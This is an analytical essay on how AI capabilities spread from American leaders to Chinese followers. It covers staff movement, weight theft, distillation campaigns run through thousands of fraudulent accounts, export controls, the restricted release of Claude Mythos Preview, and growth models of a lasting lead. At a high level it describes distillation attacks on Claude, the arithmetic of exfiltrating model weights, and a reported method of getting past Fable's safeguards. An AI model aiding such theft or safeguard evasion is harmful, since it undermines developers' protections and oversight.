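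People who change employers can bring details that the papers leave out. By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought this was the main way efficiency improvements spread. For example, researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI. But others move towards the leaders, which pay more. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States. Job changes therefore probably do more to narrow the gaps between American laboratories than to help China catch up.

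Some employees also take documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was involved with technology companies in China. Such files can save a follower years of design work, but the follower would still have to get the chips made.

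A thief who took the parameters of a finished model could use it at once without paying to train it, though the benefit would fade. In the example with the 10-point gap, a follower that stole the leader's newest model would catch up immediately. But its own research would be no faster than before, so half of the gap would return after seven months. The follower would have to steal repeatedly to stay level.

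### Training on a leader's answers

Distillation lets a follower learn from a model without stealing it. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and records its answers, along with any reasoning it shows. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Laboratories often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses competitors of doing it to Claude in breach of the company's terms of service.

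Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American schools. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, are enough to distil R1.

The savings are hard to measure because they vary widely between tests. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind. A model usually needs a lot of its own trial and error to reason well on many kinds of task, and distillation cannot replace the computing power this takes.

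The reported campaigns grew quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax held over 13 million of them. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

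Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. By September, according to ThePrint, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It attributed another 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic also said Moonshot was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's.

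In a joint advisory that month, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) made similar accusations against six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The Chinese government rejected the claims.

Other observers think distillation matters much less. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that distillation could have contributed only a relatively small part of Kimi K3's ability. In this view, Moonshot succeeded mainly by improving and enlarging every part of its training, including the data, the algorithms and the model. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, so its answers probably shaped only the last stage of training.

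The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a similar problem. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models for R1 and V3, its other main model, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But most of them came out after R1's release in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The models released after R1 could have helped with later versions of DeepSeek's products, but not with the original R1.

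Counts of exchanges are good evidence of how hard a company tried to copy a model, but much weaker evidence of how far it succeeded. Anthropic and the US government have reasons to emphasise copying, and supporters of open models have reasons to play it down. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving fits the evidence best. A saving of that size would make distillation very useful to followers but would not explain most of what they can do. Distillation may already be becoming less important, since Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%.

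### Finding it independently

Followers also make their own discoveries. A company with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that save computation, and DeepSeek has found several. But Epoch AI points out that testing new methods takes a lot of computing power too. Laboratories use more of it on experiments than on training the models they release. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of computing power, developed modern language models, the laws that relate their performance to their size, and reasoning models.

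China's advantage may be the number of companies it has building competitive models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens, including Meituan, a food-delivery company whose LongCat 2.0 was trained entirely on Chinese chips. If twelve companies each have an independent 10% chance of working out a leader's secret method within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%. The true figure would be lower, because many of these companies work on the same ideas and their chances are not independent. If a company that succeeds publishes an open-weight model, the others can study it.

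### How cheaper computation helps both sides

Even if followers copied nothing, they would gradually match the leader's older abilities, because training keeps getting cheaper. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price of a given amount of computation on AI chips was halving about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. At those rates, a dollar buys about 3.6 times as much training after one year and ten times as much after 22 months.

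Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given ability as time passes. The performance effect is that each developer can afford greater abilities for the same money. Suppose a new ability requires the training that $1 billion buys today. Counting that amount of training as 1, three developers with fixed budgets could afford the following:

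| Developer | Today | After 22 months | After 44 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, $1 billion | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Follower, $100 million | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| University, $10 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The follower gets the new ability after 22 months, and the university gets it after 44. By then the leader can do a hundred times as much training as the ability requires, and has probably found other abilities that nobody else can reach. The follower is still 22 months behind the leader, even though the first ability has spread to everyone.

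The measured lags are much shorter than 22 months, although the American leaders spend about ten times as much on computing power as some of their Chinese competitors. Training costs may now be falling faster than they did for image recognition, but copying probably explains much of why the lags are shorter. If distillation and borrowed ideas saved a follower three quarters of its training costs, the tenfold gap would shrink to two and a half times, and falling costs would close the rest in about nine months.

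Followers catch up more easily when further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing by improving while everyone else approaches the same level. AI that writes routine emails may already have reached this point. In lawsuits and cyberattacks, improvement remains useful because success depends on being better than the opponent.

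Leaders can also raise their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If the leader in the table tripled its budget and the follower did not, the follower would be about 32 months behind instead of 22. Pilz and colleagues expected rising investment to lengthen the leaders' advantage for at least a few years, but thought such fast growth could not continue indefinitely.

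The access effect can still be very fast for models that have already been built. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A leader that depends on keeping a particular ability scarce therefore has little time before others have it too, even if the leader is always first with the next one.

### Running the models and using them well

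A follower with an equally good model may not have enough computing power to run it at scale. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Suppose two countries have the same model, but the leader can run a million copies and the follower 100,000. A drug search that would take one copy 10 million days would take the leader ten days and the follower a hundred. The follower would get the result three months later, even though both countries' models score the same on benchmarks.

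Computing power will matter more if it stays scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In *AI and International Security* (2026), OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues ask whether computing power could become a decisive resource for national power. They estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. As of February 2026, they thought nobody had found a way to use that much output to fundamentally change a country's power.

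Followers' models are often cheaper to run, which makes up for some of this. On cyber tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A lower price can reflect a smaller profit as well as less computation, so the difference in chips needed may be smaller than the difference in price.

Some dangerous uses also need very little computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six versions, so a tenfold advantage in chips would not have protected those users.

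Skill in using a model is harder to measure. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that businesses still prefer closed models because open ones are harder to install, support and supervise. A small lag also matters little if the follower's model is not yet good enough for paid work. R1 was only 130 days behind, but Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for anything economically valuable.

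A leader can also have trouble using its models. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

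## Whether the spread of AI techniques can be blocked, and at what cost

Copying greatly helps followers keep up with a leader, so a leader that wants to keep its gains may try to stop it. Governments have tried to keep important technologies to themselves before, as Britain did with textile machinery for nearly a century and the United States did with the atomic bomb.

### Britain's textile machines

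In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled British workers for jobs abroad. Workers who ignored an official warning to come home could lose their property in Britain. In 1750 Parliament banned the export of equipment for making wool and silk, and in 1774 it did the same for cotton and linen equipment.

People carried much of the knowledge of mechanized cotton spinning out of Britain in their heads. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire in 1771, and by 1784 a German merchant had built a copy near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice of one of Arkwright's partners, sailed for New York in 1789 and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The Rhode Island merchant who hired him already owned spinning machines, but nobody there could get them to work well.

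Smugglers got machines past customs officers, often in pieces. By 1825 about 2,000 skilled British workers were living on the Continent. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

By then the machinery ban was hurting British machine makers, because foreign customers bought from local firms instead. One of the largest was John Cockerill's Belgian company, whose founder's father had emigrated from Lancashire. Britain still made about half of the world's cotton cloth in mid-century. Its cheap coal, experienced workers and enormous mills were harder to copy than a machine, and they probably did more than the bans to keep it ahead.

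### Four years with the only bomb

The American nuclear monopoly was much shorter. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had thought the most likely date was 1953.

The US government tried to control both nuclear knowledge and the supply of uranium. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The two countries had also been buying as much of the world's uranium ore as they could since 1944.

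Soviet spies got around the secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which is consistent with Soviet physicists testing a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951.

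Spies could not supply uranium. Soviet troops found about 100 tonnes of it in Germany in 1945, and miners in East Germany and Czechoslovakia dug up more. The Soviet Union also had to build reactors and factories to turn it into plutonium. This work took most of the four years, even though Fuchs had delivered the design at the start.

The monopoly on the atomic bomb brought the United States little political gain. While it lasted, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had about 50 bombs when the blockade began in 1948. It sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs. It defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one. The secrecy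 towards Britain achieved even less, because Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Controls on AI hardware resemble the attempt to buy up the world's uranium. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted sales of chip-making machines too.

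The controls on chipmaking machines have worked best. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and China has had to do without them. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers reportedly built a prototype by 2025, but it had not yet made a working chip. Chinese firms can still make AI chips with older machines. But Huawei's Ascend chips are less powerful than Nvidia's latest, according to OODA Loop's *China's AI Chip Pivot Accelerates as US Export Restrictions Bite*, and developers have to rewrite their code to use the Ascend chips.

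Controls on chips have leaked more, partly because American policy keeps changing. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Trump administration relaxed some restrictions in December 2025 and began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case the next month. In March 2026, prosecutors brought three smuggling cases. A defender of the controls quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that technology for checking a chip's location could make smuggling negligible, and that the controls raise China's costs considerably even with current smuggling.

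Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such computing power. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, reports that the company has dropped a $150 million deal for chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for replacements in Europe. A person familiar with Moonshot said the computing power available in China could not make up the shortfall.

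These controls cost the leader sales. When the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $5.5 billion charge (Kahn, 2025, *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*), equal to about 8% of its profit in the previous financial year. China has since barred foreign AI chips from its state-funded data centres, so Huawei gets orders that Nvidia might have won, much as Cockerill once got orders that British machine makers could not fill. Data-centre owners elsewhere in Asia also lose business, and The Business Times reports that they are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

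### Guarding the weights

A leader can sell access to a model without giving anyone its weights, the file of trained parameters. It can help protect the file by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold it. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes. A thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs a little over eight hours to copy it. If the leader limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the theft takes about five weeks, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic has used such limits since 2025.

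Limits on access to a model do not help once other people have copies of it, and copies can leak without sophisticated hacking. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model.

Spies from a major power would be much harder to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory and concludes that protection against the most capable states will take far more investment. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well laboratories have done since, because a laboratory may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one. In early 2023, for example, a hacker read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum, but the public did not hear of it until mid-2024.

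Tight security also slows research. Scientists need to run, inspect and change the models they work on, and every restriction on moving files or entering a building makes this harder. A government could order its laboratories to accept slower research, but a company whose competitors have looser rules might fall behind.

### Stopping distillation

Selling access to a model lets competitors train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models. Distillation is not illegal, so preventing it falls mostly to the companies that sell the models.

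Safeguards against distillation seem to have had some success. Anthropic estimates that its defences stop at least 90% of the collection of its models' outputs for distillation, and there are now signs of delays in China. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that better safeguards were part of the reason.

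Followers blocked by one supplier can turn to another. Faisal reports that Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use. Blocking distillation therefore works only if every company with a sufficiently good model takes part. It cannot work for an open-weight model, because a follower can run the model on its own computers and ask it as many questions as it likes.

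tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list distillation among several ways in which Chinese developers benefit from American work. The others include smuggled chips, espionage and practice tasks for training AI, which they buy from other companies. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and seems relatively easy to fix.

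Restrictions can also send honest customers to the follower. Lindy, an American AI start-up, moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, according to TechCentral.ie. Tighter limits on American models would give other companies another reason to switch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A leader can also keep a model from the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model. Anthropic thought it was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare.

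About 50 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, would join the project. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

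The best-known comparison uses the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. About three weeks later, at the end of April, the institute reported that GPT-5.5, from the American competitor OpenAI, had finished the attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, finished it in one of ten, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

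| Model | Who could use it | Full attacks in first ten attempts | Time after the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations at first | 3 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | General public | 2 | About 3 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone able to run it, once its weights came out | 1 | About 14 weeks |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. If two models each succeeded a quarter of the time, their scores would still differ by at least one success in about four out of five comparisons. But GPT-5.5 also did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the institute's expert-level tasks, which test single skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores as 71.4% and 68.6%.

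Mythos kept a lead on harder tests. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company network test in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The new version also beat a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

Kimi K3 was further behind than its one success suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that K3 was significantly worse than the newest leading models, both at attacking the company network and at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may explain this. Safeguards that block dangerous requests also withhold the answers a follower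 would need to copy those skills.

The restriction may have protected less than it appeared to. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found flaws just as well but needed more help from the user. Defenders still used their head start, and by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, although Anthropic said that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

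### From withholding models to withholding skills

Anthropic soon found a way to sell most of what it had held back, by offering the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, which has safeguards that limit its help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos for work in these areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company loses much less revenue this way than if it withheld the whole model.

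The safeguards are not perfect, and a government may want further restrictions. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company therefore had to shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

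Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of getting past Fable's safeguards, but said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws. If that is right, the order took customers away from an American company without keeping the ability to find those flaws from anyone. The government later lifted the controls. A cut-off like this would work much better if the leader had no domestic competitors, or if the government restricted the leader and its competitors at the same time.

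### Could China fall nine months behind?

By late 2026, American companies and the US government were tightening several of these barriers together. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as a result.

Nine months is a plausible upper limit for the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure on 3 December, and the lag will grow until someone releases a better open-weight model. The new chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. If GLM-5.5 comes out at the end of March and nothing better appears first, the lag will reach about seven months. It will reach nine if nothing better appears until early June, and Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, may not be ready until around then.

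A rough calculation of costs gives a similar figure. Suppose distillation had saved a follower two thirds of the computation it needed for training. Losing distillation completely would triple the follower's training costs. If those costs fell as fast as Pilz and colleagues found for image recognition, the follower would wait about ten months before the same budget bought the same model. It could shorten the wait by spending more or by distilling someone else's model.

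But a nine-month gap would require all of China's many developers to go half a year without releasing anything better than K3.1 Pro. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says the model's new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. The reports of delays come from unnamed people, and GLM-5.5 may also be late for ordinary technical reasons, since it is much larger than its predecessor. The new chip rule had been in force for only a week when those reports appeared, so most of its expected effect had not yet happened.

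A lag of five to seven months during 2027 therefore seems more likely than one of nine months. Even the shorter lag would be a success for the American restrictions, but it could shrink quickly if Chinese companies found other suppliers or the US government changed its policy again.

### What a leader must give up

All these measures leave most foreign customers free to buy American AI. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson argues that a leader determined to stop diffusion would have to go much further and prevent its own companies from making many profitable sales.

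Davidson's argument starts from the fact that making what AI designs takes factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. If American AI could design excellent robots, an American company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build them with German machines. But the robots and the factories would then be in Germany, along with the next generation of robots they helped to build, and German engineers could take the robots apart and learn from them.

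If only one American company has such AI, it can charge the German factories almost everything the advice is worth, but if several have it, they will undercut each other and the factories will keep most of the gain. Each company also has a reason to sell before its competitors do, even if the United States would be stronger if none of them sold. The government would have to stop all of them from selling, and Chinese suppliers might then take the business.

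Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the leading country produces 25% of the world's output. If it sells its AI everywhere, its economy and the rest of the world's both grow by 30%, so its share stays at 25%. If it keeps the AI at home, its economy grows by 20% and the rest of the world's by 5%. Its share then rises to 27.6%, but the country is about 8% poorer than if it had sold the AI everywhere. A government that cared only about relative power might accept this, but voters and companies probably would not.

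Davidson sees two main exceptions. A small group that had seized power could ignore the companies' objections. An alliance could keep its technology from authoritarian countries while its members continued to trade with each other. The alliance seems much more realistic, because the United States and its allies already restrict chips together and produce more than half of the world's output. It would also contain more of the factories that AI needs than the leading country alone, so it would lose fewer profitable sales. But each member would learn from the others, and the leading country would have to share its lead with them.

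### Would automated laboratories leak less?

A reader of Davidson's essay objected that diffusion might slow even if no one tried to block it. Like Bostrom, the reader thought few humans would know the important secrets once AI did most of the research. A laboratory could stop its AI systems from talking to outsiders more easily than it could silence a whole industry. A leader with better AI could also defend its computers better.

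The objection also concerns speed. Suppose engineers need a year to take apart a foreign product and copy it. If AI has made the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader makes what used to be ten years of progress in that year, so the copy works but is badly out of date.

Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as well as invention, since a copier does the same kind of work and starts with more clues. But this is true only if the copier has good AI of its own or can rent the leader's. If two American companies compete to sell their best models, a German firm could use one of them to copy American products. A company without competitors could train its models to refuse to help with copying.

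Davidson also doubted that spies and hackers account for much diffusion today. OpenAI's release of o1 helped others build reasoning models, and distillation relies on products on sale. Automating the researchers would have stopped neither, though it would have done more to stop staff from taking methods to new employers.

Automating research also creates a new weakness. Slater could pass on the design of one set of machines and Fuchs that of one bomb, but a thief who copied the weights of an AI system that did a laboratory's research would gain the ability to do new research as well as much of the existing knowledge. The thief would still need enough chips to run the system, so chip controls would become more valuable as research became automated.

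The reader's argument is therefore strongest for a leader that has automated its research, guards its weights very well and keeps its best systems off the market. No laboratory is in that position yet. People still manage the research at the leading laboratories, which depend on selling their models to pay for it.

### How long each part can stay closed

A single barrier to copying knowledge achieves little, because a follower will use the fastest route still open. Suppose a new method would reach the follower in four months through products on sale, in eight through theft and in twelve through people who change jobs. If the leader blocks only the first route, it gains four months, because the follower still gets the method through theft after eight. To gain eight months, the leader has to stop the theft as well.

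Hardware controls have less of this problem, because a follower needs chips no matter how it learned the method. They also have the best record of any controls so far. The estimates below are rough judgements based on evidence from 2022 to 2026, and much faster progress in AI could change them.

| What the leader tries to close | How long it can probably last | Main cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|
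| Knowledge that something is possible | Until the first release or announcement | Keeping the product secret |
| Research methods | Months, perhaps longer in an automated laboratory | Slower exchange of ideas and tighter limits on staff |
| Answers that a follower can distil | Months, if all sellers of similar models cooperate | Lost customers and constant policing |
| A dangerous skill, through restricted release | Weeks against a close competitor, months against open-weight models | Lost sales, or safeguards that annoy customers |
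| Weights | Until the first successful theft | Expensive security and slower research |
| Large supplies of the best chips | Several years, with leaks | Lost sales and a stronger foreign chip industry |
| The most advanced chip-making machines | Probably until about 2030 or later | Lost sales, mostly for allied companies |

A leader can afford most of these measures separately. Ending foreign sales of its best AI would be expensive, but unless it does so, followers will probably keep learning from each new model within months.

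## Whether a short lead grows before it is copied away

A leader whose methods leak within months could still keep its gains if it grew so fast in those months that rivals could no longer catch up by copying. Two models describe how this might happen. Tom Davidson's, in the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, requires only that growth speed up as an economy gets larger. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models how a lead in AI feeds back into investment and further research, and when that lead grows or shrinks.

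### When the larger economy grows faster

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more of both. He thinks this would make growth faster and faster, although he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed it up much.

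His equation for a country's output is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times the output at that moment, so a country that is 25% larger also has a growth rate 25% higher.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 100 and the follower with 80, k is 0.0005, and the two countries neither trade nor copy each other.

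| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 5% a year |
| 10 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 | 10% a year |
| 15 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 20% a year |
| 19 | 2,000 | 333 | 6 | 100% a year |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it must stop being realistic before then. But Davidson thinks an economy with the best possible technology could double in weeks, which would leave room for growth to speed up a great deal.

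The follower in this example never falls further behind in time. It reaches an output of 200 in year 15, five years after the leader did, and it was already five years behind at the start. The ratio rises because the leader grows more and more in five years. Davidson's equation implies that

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 1 + gL,

where g is the leader's current growth rate and L is the follower's calendar lag in years. In year 19, g is 100% and L is five, so the leader is six times as large.

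If the lag were only six months, a leader growing at 100% a year would be 1.5 times as large as the follower. To be ten times as large, it would have to grow at 1,800% a year, doubling every two weeks. A six-month lag in AI might become a longer lag in output if the follower were slow to build factories. Even so, growth would have to be extraordinarily fast for a lead of a few months to make one economy much larger than another, and copying would shorten the lag further.

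### Why the leader needs half of the world economy

The equation assumes that each country uses only its own output. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so Davidson thinks the size of the whole trading bloc matters more. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If everyone had the same AI and the other 75% formed a bloc without the United States, the bloc would start out growing three times as fast. A leader or its bloc therefore has to begin with more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else.

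A lead in AI might take a country past that mark. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could. Going from 1:3 to 8:3 would bring the American share to 73%. Britain made its gains over many decades, though, while the United States would have to make its own before its rivals had similar AI. An alliance is the easier route, since the United States and its allies already produce over half of the world's output.

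No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that left the world market would lose output. In one scenario in the Forethought essay, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. If its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months, and if it doubled every week, in 11 days. Davidson thinks the leader might not have to stop trading, because threatening to stop could win it terms that let it pull ahead.

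That scenario assumes everyone suffers equally, but some suppliers are much harder to replace than others. For example, ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips, could refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait six months until a follower had AI that was nearly as good. The leader would then have to share its gains with ASML or spend months learning to build the machines itself, and either would use up some of its lead.

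Davidson finds the copying objection more convincing than the trade objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the last century because they could adopt technology others had already invented. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

A bloc that made this effort would also have to stay together. If 51 out of 100 people with equal shares of the economy can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together. This is less of a problem for a single large country, because its government can stop regions from breaking away.

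Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need more than half of the world's productive machinery and buildings, which are worth about $400 trillion in total. Suppose it started with $1 trillion of them and had nine months before a competitor's AI caught up. If its stock doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. If its stock doubled once a year, which was his estimate for the period soon after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that a company might not try this until an intelligence explosion had made its AI much more capable, which would make faster doubling more plausible. He still thinks a company would be unlikely to succeed, partly because its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

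### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

Davidson's second argument does not depend on growth continuing to accelerate. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest in space might eventually increase its output a billionfold, provided it did not run out of raw materials.

Suppose a leader has 90% of the world's output because its technology is far ahead. Once it has invented nearly everything there is to invent, the others will catch up by copying. But if the leader has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, its lead becomes permanent, because the others can copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

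A country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of the new resources in space, which would maintain its share without increasing it. It would get more if whoever arrived first could keep everyone else out, but Davidson leaves open whether they could. A short lead would be enough only if the leader could build up its industry in space before the lead ended and then defend what it had claimed. Other countries would have good reason to object before it had finished.

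### RAND's model of a growing lead

In Sytsma's model, a leading bloc and a following bloc compete after the arrival of AGI, which can do any work that people can. The follower may lag in technology, meaning how good its AI is, in deployment, meaning how widely its economy uses AI, and in the hardware that runs it. The model tracks these three gaps, written x, z and h, and uses them to calculate the income gap, y. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so a gap of zero means they are level and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

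The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages such as better laboratories widen all three gaps. After this advantage has faded, the gaps change at the following yearly rates:

technology: λx·x + β·z

deployment: ρ·x + λz·z − τ(z − h)

hardware: λh·h + μ·y

The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h, meaning the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware advantage allows. The technology gap then also depends on h instead of z, because a bloc learns only from the AI it runs.

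| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
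| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

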